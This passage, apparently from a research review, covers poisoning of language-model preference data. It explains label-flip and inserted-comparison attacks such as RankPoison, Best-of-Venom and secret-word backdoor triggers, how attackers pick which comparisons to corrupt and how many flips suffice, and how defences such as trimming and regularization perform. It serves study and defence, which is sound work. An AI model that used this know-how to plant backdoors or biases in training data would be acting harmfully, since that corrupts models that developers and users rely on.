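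At p = 0.3, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.75 times the loss on the opposite label. It may be badly off on any single comparison, but it is right on average. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − p and wrong with probability p. Averaged over these two cases, the terms for the wrong label cancel, and the loss on the true label has a coefficient of [(1 − p)² − p²] / (1 − 2p), which equals 1.

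The correction works well against the noise it assumes. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped at random. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.88 after ordinary DPO and 0.99 after corrected DPO, the same as with clean labels. Applying the correction to a reward model and then training with PPO raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. But the correction can't restore lost information. In their analysis, it still needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many comparisons as clean data would, the same factor as in the previous section. It also needs a value for p, which developers have to estimate or tune.

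Yang and colleagues gave the correction the true flip rate of 30%. Under random flips, it reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010, the best result of any method they tried. Under the highest-impact flips, it raised the divergence from 0.155 to 0.304. Under the targeted attack, it raised the divergence from 0.289 to 1.079, the worst result of any method.

They attribute the failure to the correction's assumption that flips are random and independent, which targeted flips violate. At the start of training, the correction multiplies the whole gradient by 1/(1 − 2p), which is 2.5 when p = 0.3. After random flips, 70% of the clean gradient points the right way and 30% the wrong way. That leaves 40%, which the correction restores to 100%. If an attacker instead flips the 30% of comparisons that contribute 60% of the gradient, only 40% still points the right way, and the total is −20%. The correction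 scales the gradient without changing its sign, so it enlarges this error to −50%.

The amplification continues later in training. Under ordinary DPO, the push from a comparison fades as the model comes to agree with its label, falling to 0.12 at a margin of 2. Chowdhury and colleagues show that their correction adds p/(1 − 2p) to this strength, or 0.75 at a 30% flip rate, so the push at that margin is 0.87 and never falls below 0.75. They point out that the correction therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction on flipped comparisons, which is harmless on average as long as right labels outweigh wrong ones. Under the targeted attack, ordinary DPO's weights ended 30.7 units from the clean model's, while the corrected model's ended between 54 and 58 units away, overshooting the target at about 40 units.

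A developer might face this problem at much lower rates of attack. Suppose a quarter of a dataset's labels are wrong at random, and an attacker has also reversed the comparisons about one medicine. A correction for 25% noise would rightly double the weakened training signal on most subjects, but it would also double the signal to leave out the medicine's warning.

### Removing the comparisons that could do most harm

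Yang and colleagues propose a defence that limits the influence of the comparisons where a flip could matter most, without trying to find which ones were flipped. A flip changes the sign of v_i but not its length, so the length of βv_i shows how much a flip could matter whether or not one has taken place. Trimming ranks all comparisons by this length before training and discards the top K, where K is the largest number of flips the developer wants to guard against. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

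The team combined both versions with regularization, a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their starting values. They also tested three existing methods. DR-DPO gives less weight to comparisons that the model fits badly, while WDPO and KLDPO are meant for cases where the preferences in training differ from those in use. The table shows each method's divergence from the clean policy. In the column without corruption, trimming used K = 0 and the noise correction used p = 0, so both are the same as ordinary DPO.

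| Method | No corruption | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularization only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and regularization | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
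| Soft trimming and regularization | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trimming worked best against the highest-impact flips, cutting the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This was the easiest possible test, because the attacker and the defender ranked the comparisons in the same way and the defender knew how many flips there were, so trimming removed exactly the flipped comparisons. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, and trimming a clean dataset by the same amount gave the same figure. Soft trimming on clean data gave only 0.007.

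Trimming did slightly worse than no defence against the targeted attack, with a divergence of 0.335 compared with 0.289. It removed 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped comparisons, along with 27,768 correct ones. The share of wrong labels fell only from 30% to 25% among the 112,000 comparisons that remained. The correct comparisons it removed were also among the most influential, so trimming weakened the attack somewhat but also removed a good deal of the clean data's influence.

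The method guarantees that, for any set of up to K flips, the average gradient on the trimmed data differs from the clean one by at most the effect of discarding data plus K/(N − K) times the highest impact among the remaining comparisons. With 48,000 comparisons trimmed and 112,000 left, that multiplier is 0.43. The clean gradient at the start of training is at most half the average impact, so with this many flips the guarantee does not rule out an attack that reverses the gradient. The guarantee is much tighter when K is small.

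Most of the protection against the targeted attack came from regularization, which on its own reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding trimming lowered it by a further 9%, to 0.118. But regularization limits how much the model learns from correct labels as well as wrong ones. On clean data it moved the policy 0.069 away from the clean result, farther than randomly flipping 30% of the labels moved ordinary DPO. The trade-off was stronger for WDPO and KLDPO, which had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack but were almost as far from the clean policy when there was no attack.

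DR-DPO failed in much the same way as the noise correction. Once a model has begun to fit the attacker's labels, the correct comparisons look like the mistakes, which is a problem for any filter that relies on the loss.

At lower poisoning rates, regularization can do more damage than it prevents. In the three-dataset experiment, every regularized method was further from the clean policy than ordinary DPO when 5% of labels were flipped. On HH-RLHF, for instance, the divergence was 0.039 with regularization and 0.015 without. At 10%, the methods were about even on Stanford Human Preferences, and ordinary DPO was still closer to the clean policy on the other two datasets. Regularization helped on all three only from 20% upwards, and few attackers could control that much of a dataset. These tests used a single penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might do less damage.

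Choosing how much to trim is also hard. With 20% of labels flipped, regularized trimming beat ordinary DPO at every trimming level from zero to 32% of the data. Trimming without regularization generally did worse the more it removed. The researchers could pick the best level by comparing each result with the clean policy, which a developer under attack would not have.

A small test suggests that the same pattern may hold beyond log-linear policies. Yang and colleagues added a layer of eight nonlinear units to the policy and trained it on 6,000 comparisons, with a targeted attack on 30% of them. The divergence was 0.213 with ordinary DPO, 0.297 with trimming, 0.141 with regularization and 0.115 with both. The impact of a flip changes during training in this policy, and recalculating it every 500 steps lowered the divergence with both methods to 0.106. The network is too small for these results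 to show much about language models with billions of parameters.

### The limits from learning theory

The contrast between random and chosen errors is much older than preference training and doesn't depend on DPO. In learning theory, it is usually stated for yes-or-no questions, and a comparison can be put in that form by asking whether the first answer is better than the second.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied labels that each flip independently with probability p. Their learner considers a finite list of rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. The true rule disagrees only with flipped labels, at a rate of p. A rule that is wrong in a share d of cases disagrees at a rate of

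d(1 − p) + (1 − d)p = p + d(1 − 2p)

The wrong rule therefore looks worse by d(1 − 2p), which is positive whenever p is below one half. At a flip rate of 30%, a rule that is wrong in 10% of cases disagrees with 34% of the labels, while the true rule disagrees with 30%. The gap is small, but a learner can detect it with enough examples, so random noise is tolerable at any rate below one half.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the opposite extreme, in which an adversary has some probability of replacing each example with any example and label it likes. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the state of the learning algorithm. A learner can achieve an error rate of at most ε only if the rate of malicious errors stays below ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 10% the limit is about 9.1%, and for 1% it is about 0.99%.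 *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that collecting more data doesn't raise this limit.

Suppose two rules differ only in a share ε of cases, and an adversary controls a share η of the examples. Honest examples of the disputed cases then make up a share (1 − η)ε of the data. The adversary uses all of its examples on those same cases, with the opposite label. When η = (1 − η)ε, which means η = ε/(1 + ε), the learner sees equal evidence for both rules and cannot tell which is true.

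This limit assumes that the learner must give one answer in every case. For some problems, a learner that may guess at random in disputed cases can tolerate a noise rate of nearly 2ε/(1 + 2ε), according to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*. For an error of 10%, that is 16.7% instead of 9.1%, still far below the 50% limit for random noise. More recent theory also finds this contrast with random noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) states that in several adversarial models, the best achievable error is essentially no lower than the noise rate.

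The medicine example has a narrow target. A rule that favours the warning and a rule that favours leaving it out disagree on 200 of the 40,000 comparisons, so ε is 0.5%. An attacker can balance the evidence by adding 200 comparisons with the opposite label, which make up 0.4975% of the enlarged dataset, exactly the limit of ε/(1 + ε). An attacker who can flip existing labels needs only 100, because each flip removes a right label and adds a wrong one. Honest disagreement lowers the number further. If 16% of the honest labels about the medicine already favoured leaving out the warning, 68 well-chosen flips would be enough.

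## How corruption is aimed, and how few comparisons it takes

The figure of 68 flips in the medicine example assumes that the attacker knows which comparisons to corrupt. What the attacker wants to change affects how many such comparisons there are and how hard they are to find.

The narrowest target is a single answer. An attacker may want the reward model to score it above other answers, which Wu and colleagues call promotion, or below them, which they call demotion. Their examples of demotion are a firm that wants to lower the ranking of a competitor's product and someone who wants to keep vaccine information out of a chatbot's replies. A topic is a wider target, covering every comparison about one medicine, for example, or about hate speech. Some attackers target a trait, such as length or tone, that can vary in answers on any subject. Others want the model to mention a particular company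 or group and to praise or criticise it. An attacker can also make the model's behaviour change only when a trigger is present, as Rando and Tramèr did with a secret word that makes the model give harmful answers to any request.

Honest labels counteract some of these targets more than others. Almost every comparison carries some information about length, because two answers rarely have the same number of words. Perhaps only a few hundred comparisons concern a particular medicine, and none contain a secret trigger word until the attacker adds it. An attacker who wants longer answers therefore has to outweigh honest labels from across the dataset, while one who uses a secret trigger word has no honest labels about that word to outweigh.

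### Picking the comparisons closest to the target

To promote an answer by flipping labels, an attacker looks for comparisons in which a similar answer lost. Wu and colleagues measure how close the rejected answer in each comparison is to the target, then flip the labels of the closest comparisons until they reach their limit on flips. To demote an answer, they do the same with the preferred answers. Closeness can mean a small distance between the two answers' numerical representations, or a small difference between the scores that a clean reward model gives them.

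They also tried a method that estimates how changing each label would alter the trained reward model, then flips the labels that would help the target most. This takes too much computation for a reward model built on a large language model, so they relied on closeness there. In the other tasks, closeness often did about as well and sometimes better. An annotator with no technical knowledge could apply the closeness rule by eye.

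Wu and colleagues chose difficult targets, promoting the item a clean reward model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest. For promotion, the attack success rate is the share of other items that the target matches or beats. The items were answers to questions in the safety task, Amazon reviews in the recommendation task, and short movement sequences in the control tasks, which used simulated robots and Atari games.

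| Task | Labels flipped | Success in promoting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Safety answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Hopper robot | 5% | over 60% |
| Hopper robot | 10% | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker robots | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

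The safety dataset contained 30,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, so 0.3% is about 90 flips. Demotion worked equally well at that rate. Wu and colleagues see repetition in the data as a key reason so few flips were enough. The dataset draws on a fairly small set of prompts and answers, so many comparisons contain the same or nearly the same answer. Flipping those comparisons directly reverses much of the evidence about the target, so the reward model doesn't have to generalise from loosely similar cases. The robots' movements came from a random controller, so close copies were presumably rare.

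The safety result is also the least reliable in the table. Because the experiment takes so much compute, the result comes from one training run with one target in each direction, whereas the other figures average five runs. Promoting an answer with few near-copies in the data might take many more flips.

An attacker would also have to flip the right comparisons. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 annotators labelled the larger PKU-SafeRLHF collection of about 330,000 items, or about 4,700 each. Ninety flips are only 2% of one person's work, but if the developer assigns the work at random, one annotator sees about one in 70 of the comparisons closest to the target. Four colluding annotators would see nearly 6% of them, the same as their share of the whole dataset. Incomplete access may not be a great obstacle, since success in the control tasks fell only slowly when the attacker knew just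 part of the dataset.

### RankPoison and the choice of close calls

Ranking by closeness doesn't account for a flip's other effects on the model. Suppose the shorter answer in a safety comparison refuses to help with a crime and the longer one gives instructions. Flipping the label rewards length, but it also rewards helping with the crime. Enough such flips would make the trained model visibly worse.

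*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RankPoison, a selection method designed to avoid this problem. The attacker, who can only flip labels, wants the model to write longer answers but remain harmless. Longer answers cost users more because commercial services charge by the token. The experiments used the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset of about 330,000 comparisons and a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters.

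RankPoison starts with the comparisons in which the preferred answer is shorter than the rejected one, since only these favour the longer answer once flipped. A quality filter then keeps the pairs whose two answers a clean reward model scores most nearly equally, up to a quarter of the dataset. Of these, RankPoison flips the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of all comparisons, or about 16,500.

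The filter works because reversing the label on a pair with margin m increases its loss by exactly m, from −log σ(m) to −log σ(−m). Flipping a pair with a small margin therefore conflicts very little with what the reward model would otherwise learn about harmlessness. In terms of the feature differences v_i, RankPoison selects comparisons in which the two answers differ greatly in length but hardly at all in quality. Together, the flips push the reward model strongly towards length and only weakly against quality.

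Wang and colleagues added the filter to protect harmlessness, but it also makes the flips harder to tell from honest disagreement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 12% of honest annotators would choose the worse answer at a margin of 2, and 45% would do so at a margin of 0.2. A reviewer therefore has almost no reason to object to a single flipped close call. The flips are easier to spot as a group, because the longer answer wins in all of them and the length differences are unusually large.

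The team compared RankPoison with an attack called "Random Flip", also at 5%. The name is misleading because the attack draws at random only from comparisons in which the preferred answer is shorter. Every flip therefore favours length, which makes it a less selective targeted attack rather than untargeted corruption. The table calls it a random draw. An automatic classifier judged which answers were harmful.

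| | Clean labels | Random draw | RankPoison without the filter | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs in which the reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 51.7% | 50.2% |
| Average length of the language model's answers, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 116 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 82.4% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 9.9% |

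RankPoison made answers 36% longer on average and increased the share of harmful ones by about a third. Choosing comparisons at random made answers 16% longer and nearly doubled the harmful share. Without the filter, answers were 84% longer, but more than twice as many were harmful. Using the filter therefore sacrifices some of the added length to keep the model's behaviour acceptable.

With clean labels, the reward model tended to score shorter answers higher. Flipping 16,500 labels only made it neutral on length, but that was enough to make the language model write noticeably longer answers.

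An attacker doesn't need the developer's reward model to apply the filter. When Wang and colleagues measured quality with a public harmfulness classifier instead, answers averaged 91 tokens and 8.3% were harmful. RankPoison also worked on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where answers grew from 42 to 55 tokens and the harmful share stayed at about 20%. On the same data, the random draw didn't affect length but raised the harmful share to 28%.

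The attack failed at a poisoning rate of 1% (about 3,300 flips), where fewer than half of the answers were longer than the clean model's. The lowest tested rate that worked was 3% (about 9,900 flips). Above 5%, the attack weakened. The filter leaves a fixed pool of pairs, so a larger attack has to use pairs with smaller differences in length.

The same approach can target other traits. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of labels towards answers with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's responses rose from 1.7% to 76.3% by their measure.

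They also tried to confine the longer answers to questions beginning with "How". This worked almost perfectly in the reward model. The share of pairs where it scored the longer answer higher rose from 32.9% to 64.8% for "How" questions, but only from 43.6% to 44.3% for other prompts. The language model was less selective, giving longer answers than the clean model to 70.2% of "How" questions and 54.4% of other prompts. Fewer than a quarter of the comparisons involved "How" questions, so flipping 5% of the dataset meant flipping more than a fifth of those comparisons.

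### Flipping a topic and adding a name

An attacker who wants to flip comparisons across a whole topic only needs a way to recognise that topic. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) imagine a developer who uses somebody else's training software to make a model less hateful. The software secretly runs a classifier over the developer's comparisons, finds those that contain hate speech and flips some of them.

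The dataset had 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, and the classifier found hate speech in a quarter of them. The software flipped 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the hate-speech comparisons, or roughly 390 to 1,550 flips (6–25% of the whole dataset). The training signal about hate speech should scale by 1 − 2p, so flipping 25% of these comparisons should halve it, flipping 50% should remove it, and flipping 100% should reverse it.

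Entezami and Naseh used a clean reward model to score the language models' answers. Training against a corrupted reward model noticeably changed these scores, generally lowering them, even when the software had flipped only a quarter of the comparisons on the topic. One language model did not follow this pattern. All the language models were small, with fewer than a billion parameters.

This attack was precisely targeted but not small: when the software flipped every comparison on the topic, one reward model's overall accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1%. The corrupted reward models also gave relevant samples higher scores than the clean ones did, and Entezami and Naseh infer from this that the corrupted models encourage hate speech. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only the differences between a model's own scores matter. Two reward models can agree on every comparison even if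 one gives higher scores throughout.

Flipping labels can't make a model talk about a company that never appears in the data. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore let its attacker add comparisons. The attacker tried to make a model mention one of six names, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood, either positively or negatively. A language model rewrote good answers to mention the name with the desired sentiment but otherwise stay close to the original.

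In most of the added comparisons, the attacker labelled the rewritten answer as better than an answer that annotators had originally rejected. In others, the attacker labelled it as better than a version that mentioned the name with the opposite sentiment. These two versions differ in little except sentiment, so a model can learn almost nothing else from comparing them. The attacker also labelled the originally rejected answer as better than the version with the opposite sentiment.

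The team added 2,000 comparisons to about 44,000 from HH-RLHF, a rate they give as 4.6%, and 3,500 to about 349,000 from Stanford Human Preferences, or 1%. They also added the rewritten answers to the examples that the language model imitates before preference training. The answers made up 2.3% and 5.1% of that data. The attack is therefore stronger than one that corrupts only comparisons.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested the reward models by pairing each rewritten answer with the good answer it came from, a comparison that did not appear in training. On HH-RLHF, the corrupted models preferred the rewritten answer in 88% of pairs, compared with 22% for a clean model. On Stanford Human Preferences, the rates were 90% and 65%. These figures are averages over the six names and both sentiments.

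In each of three rounds, the language model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. An attack counted as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded.

Praise was easier to plant than criticism. Ten of the twelve positive attacks ended with the wanted mention in at least 95% of top-ranked answers, while five of the negative ones ended at about 3% or less. The successful attacks were also poorly aimed. A model that praises Coca Cola in almost every reply would soon attract attention, and Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may prefer to limit the mentions to certain prompts.

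### The fewest flips that force a result

These counts come from attacks people have tried, and a better attack might need fewer comparisons. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum number needed when the reward model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features.

Flips affect such a model only through the sum of their v_i, so an attacker who has found one set that works can look for a smaller set with the same sum. With n features, matching the sum means satisfying n equations, and the attacker has N labels to adjust. If N is much larger than n, many sets of changes satisfy the equations, and linear programming, a standard method, finds the smallest.

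Suppose a reward model has one feature, and the data contains three comparisons with v = 1 and another with v = 3. Flipping the comparison with v = 3 has the same effect as flipping the other three, because their values of v add up to 3. If the model has a second feature, and only the comparison with v = 3 differs on it, the sums no longer match and one flip can't replace the three. Extra comparisons therefore reduce the number of flips an attack needs by offering substitutes, while extra features increase it because fewer comparisons are interchangeable.

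Kusaka and colleagues also prove a lower limit. Let d be the list of label changes in the original attack, with one entry for each comparison, and let e be the part of d that the features can register (its projection onto the space spanned by the features). Any other list of changes z with the same effect has the same registered part, which means that the sum of z_i e_i equals the sum of e_i². The sum of z_i e_i can't exceed the total size of the changes in z multiplied by the largest entry of e, so

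number of flips ≥ (sum of e_i²) / (largest |e_i|)

The proof allows fractional changes, as if many annotators had voted on each pair and the attacker controlled some of the votes. In simulations, the smallest number of changes an attack needed fell between this limit and the sum of |e_i|, which was about three to four times the limit.

The reduction in flips on real data was moderate. Kusaka and colleagues took RankPoison attacks that flipped 5% of the labels, searched for equivalent attacks that needed fewer flips, and trained three language models on the results with DPO. The search reduced the 8,040 flips on HH-RLHF by 20–30%, and the flips on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 73,907 comparisons by 8–13%. It achieved no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features.

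Part of the reduction in flipped comparisons on HH-RLHF reflects a weaker attack. With the smallest language model, the original attack made answers 55% longer, while the attack with fewer flips made them only 27% longer. Even with the largest reduction, the attacker had to flip about 3.5% of the dataset.

The calculation treats the features as fixed, but training a full reward model changes them too. In the worst case for the developer, they change so that only one equation remains, and the minimum number of flips can drop sharply. Kusaka and colleagues warn that this case may be too pessimistic to be a practical guide. Still, the way features change during training may help explain why Wu and colleagues needed only half as many flips to reach 100% with a neural network as with a linear model trained on the same reviews.

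The minimum also applies to an attacker who wants an exact score function. An attacker who only wants one answer to score highest can accept any score function with that result, and may need fewer flips.

An attacker who writes new comparisons has more freedom, because the feature differences v_i no longer have to come from the existing data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* analyses how many added comparisons it takes to bring the trained model within a chosen distance of a target policy. It assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the setting and can write a pair of answers with any difference in features.

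For RLHF with the usual penalty, the bounds on the number of comparisons an attacker needs depend on the penalty's weight, the gap between the target and the starting model, and the existing data. For DPO, they depend on the size of the existing dataset and the parameters of the target and starting models. Comparing the two methods suggests that the farther the target is from the starting model, the more strongly DPO keeps the trained model near its starting point under attack, relative to RLHF.

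### Does the count or the share matter?

Most studies report poisoning rates, but an attacker's effort depends on the number of comparisons corrupted. The table shows both the rate and the number for the attacks described above. For RankPoison, it gives the lowest rate that worked, and for the hate speech attack, the lowest rate tested.

| Target | Corrupted comparisons | Share of the dataset | Honest comparisons that bear on the target |
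|---|---|---|---|
| One safety answer (Wu and colleagues) | about 90 | 0.3% | those with the same or a similar answer |
| A name, Stanford Human Preferences (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | 3,500 | 1% | probably few |
| Longer answers (Wang and colleagues) | about 9,900 | 3% | nearly all |
| A name, HH-RLHF (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | 2,000 | 4.6% | probably few |
| Hate speech (Entezami and Naseh) | about 390 | 6% | about a quarter |

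The studies measured success differently, so the table can't rank the attacks by efficiency. But the last column suggests why neither the number of flips nor the poisoning rate is a good guide on its own. Suppose the developer in the medicine example adds 360,000 comparisons on unrelated subjects. The dataset becomes ten times as large but still has 200 comparisons about the medicine, so between 68 and 100 flips would still cancel out the warning. The poisoning rate needed falls from about 0.2% to 0.02%. If the developer instead collects ten times as many comparisons about everything, including the medicine, the attacker needs ten times as many flips and the rate stays the same.

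An attack on a narrow target therefore depends mostly on the corrupted share of the comparisons relevant to that target. Nearly every comparison is relevant to length, so for that target this share is close to the ordinary poisoning rate. The other comparisons also matter because real models generalise. If they teach a reward model to value warnings about risks, that preference will also counteract an attack on the warning about one medicine.

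The two datasets in *Best-of-Venom* provide rough evidence that the number of corrupted comparisons matters more than their share of the dataset. Stanford Human Preferences is about eight times as large as the HH-RLHF subset, but the attacker added less than twice as many comparisons to it. The corrupted reward models preferred the rewritten answers about equally often on both, in 90% and 88% of pairs.

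However, the clean reward model for Stanford Human Preferences already preferred 65% of the rewritten answers, perhaps because language model text compares well with Reddit replies. The attack raised that figure by only 25 percentage points, compared with 66 on HH-RLHF. The lower share may have weakened the attack, but the higher starting point also left less room for an increase.

The evidence is clearer for pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from raw text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 corrupted documents could make models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number of documents needed was nearly constant, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

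There is reason to doubt that 250 comparisons would have a similar effect. Each corrupted document contained both the trigger and the gibberish, so the model could learn the behaviour by imitation. A comparison only records which of two answers was judged better, and in RLHF that judgement affects the language model indirectly.

The clean text also had no examples of the trigger to contradict the planted ones, whereas honest labels about a topic or trait weaken an attack in proportion to their number. RankPoison failed with about 3,300 flipped labels, more than 13 times the number of documents in the pretraining attack. Rando and Tramèr's secret word is closer to the pretraining trigger, because it was also absent from the honest data.

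Preference datasets are also so small that it is hard to tell whether the effect of corruption depends on the number of corrupted comparisons or on their share of the data. In a dataset of 25,000 comparisons, 250 corrupted ones make up 1%. To find out which matters, researchers would have to keep the same corrupted comparisons and add clean ones, first unrelated comparisons and then, in a separate test, honest comparisons about the target.

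## How much of the corruption reaches the trained language model

A corrupted reward model matters only if it changes the language model trained on its scores, and much of the corruption can fail to transfer. How much transfers depends on the training method, the target and whether the attacker has access to more than one stage of training.

### What reinforcement learning filters out

In RLHF, the language model learns from answers it has written itself. A corrupted reward model may give harmful answers very high scores, but those scores have no effect until the language model happens to write such an answer. An annotator who corrupts comparisons neither writes nor labels these new answers. Rando and Tramèr point out that the annotator can influence this stage only through the prompts in the comparisons, and only if the developer reuses them.

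Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts that contain a trigger. If training includes 212 such prompts and the model answers each once, the chance that it writes at least one harmful answer is 19%. With 2,127 prompts, the chance is 88%. Adding corrupted comparisons therefore helps the attacker by skewing the reward model further and by giving the language model more chances to receive the corrupted reward.

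The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits how much of the corruption gets through. With the penalty's weight β set to 1, a reward margin of 2 in favour of harmful answers multiplies their odds by only about seven, so the harmful share in the example rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. Reaching 50% would require a margin of 6.9. A reward model can therefore rank every pair the way the attacker wants and still hardly change the language model's behaviour.

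DPO has no sampling step. It trains directly on both answers in the comparison, so a flipped label raises the probability of the worse answer relative to the better one, even if the model would almost never have written the worse answer. The only remaining limit on the corruption is the pull towards the starting model, and its strength again depends on β.

### A trigger for any harmful request

Rando and Tramèr tested the whole process in 2023 on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They added a secret word to the prompts of randomly chosen comparisons about harmlessness and flipped the labels. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to mislead the reward model when the word was present. They then trained the language models with PPO and had them answer 224 test prompts with and without the word. They removed the word from the prompts before a clean reward model scored the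 answers for harmlessness, so that the word could not affect the scores.

The trigger worked on the language models only when at least about 5% of the comparisons (2,127) were poisoned, and it worked better at 10%. The threshold was the same for both model sizes and about ten times the rate that misled the reward model.

When the attack succeeded, it also worked for harmful requests on subjects that had not appeared in training. Models trained only to imitate the answers in the same corrupted data did not generalise in this way, so Rando and Tramèr attribute the generalisation to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which blocks small attacks, may therefore make larger ones more general.

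Answers to prompts without the trigger kept their average harmlessness score. But in several of the paper's sample exchanges, the models trained at the 10% rate respond to an ordinary prompt with only an ellipsis. That answer is harmless but useless, so a stable harmlessness score doesn't show that the rest of the model's behaviour was unaffected.

Running PPO through the prompts twice was one of two changes that lowered the threshold to 3%, or about 1,280 comparisons. The model was then trained on about 2,550 triggered prompts, counting repeats. This was more than in a single pass at 5%, but the attack was weaker. Repeating corrupted prompts is apparently less effective than adding new ones, which also strengthen the reward model's error.

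The other change was to corrupt only conversations about murder. The trigger then worked well on requests about murder but had little effect on other harmful topics. This fits the earlier point that a narrow target needs fewer corrupted comparisons, though 3% of the dataset is still a lot for one topic.

Rando and Tramèr conclude that RLHF is surprisingly robust to their attack, since few attackers could corrupt 5% of a dataset. They suggest that the tolerance that lets RLHF cope with disagreement among annotators also protects it from poisoning, but their results fit this explanation poorly. Tolerance of noisy labels should protect the reward model, which learns from the labels, yet corrupting 0.5% of the dataset was enough to mislead it. The resistance appeared later, when the language model had to find and learn the rewarded behaviour.

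The 5% threshold was also found in one particular setup. The comparisons came from an existing dataset, so the attacker could not tailor prompts to the model under attack. But two other conditions helped the attacker: nobody checked the labels, and PPO reused the corrupted prompts. A developer who used fresh prompts for PPO would probably never show the model the secret word during that stage.

### Easier targets and better-chosen comparisons

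An attacker needs far less corruption to make the model choose a single answer. Wu and colleagues attacked a safety reward model, then measured how often the language model trained with it chose a randomly selected target answer in response to a prompt. The rate was below 1% without an attack, 93% when they flipped 1% of the 30,000 labels, and 99% when they flipped 5%.

This result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always block corrupted preferences, but it doesn't contradict the 5% threshold for a universal trigger. The attacker again benefited from the near-copies in the data, and the language model had to learn only one answer, whereas a trigger that unlocks any harmful request has to change the answers to prompts that never appeared in training. Like the reward-model experiment, the language-model experiment was run only once.

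DPO is the more serious exception. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, repeated the trigger attack with DPO on the same 42,537 comparisons. When they picked comparisons at random, the attack required corrupting 4–5% of the dataset, about the same as with PPO. They then trained a clean model and corrupted the comparisons in which it most strongly favoured the preferred answer. They report that corrupting 0.5% of the dataset this way, or about 212 comparisons, had a similar effect.

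The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2 7B's triggered answers were after five passes through the data.

| Poisoning rate | Comparisons corrupted | Random choice | Choice by clean model's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | about 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | about 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

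By this measure, 212 chosen comparisons had as much effect as 1,700 random ones. The advantage looks smaller on the study's other measure, the change in a clean reward model's score, which was 2.46 for the chosen comparisons and 3.02 for the random ones. The advantage also took time to develop, and after two passes the model trained with 0.5% chosen comparisons had a harmfulness rating of only 2.09.

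The selection rule is the reverse of RankPoison's, which flipped pairs with small margins to avoid damaging the model's general behaviour. With a trigger, the attacker has less reason to avoid pairs with large margins, because honest labels on ordinary prompts don't directly contradict a flip that applies only when the trigger is present. Flipping those pairs gives the clearest evidence that the trigger reverses the usual preference.

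An attacker needs a good substitute for the developer's model to find these pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the top 0.5% of pairs for three models and found a 22% overlap between Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, but almost none between either of them and Llama 2 7B. An attacker who picked the wrong substitute might do little better than choosing pairs at random.

Without a trigger, making the model harmful in general required flipping about 25% of the dataset's labels even when the attacker chose which comparisons to flip, and about 50% when the flips were random, because honest labels on the same kind of prompt contradict every flipped one. The attack also grew stronger as Pathmanathan and colleagues lowered β, which controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting behaviour, because the same labels could then change the model more.

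Selection has not had this effect with PPO. Rando and Tramèr found that picking the most clearly harmful pairs misled the reward model about as much as picking pairs at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that learning in two steps, first a reward model and then a policy, weakens such attacks. That is plausible, but neither study compared the two training methods using the same selection rule.

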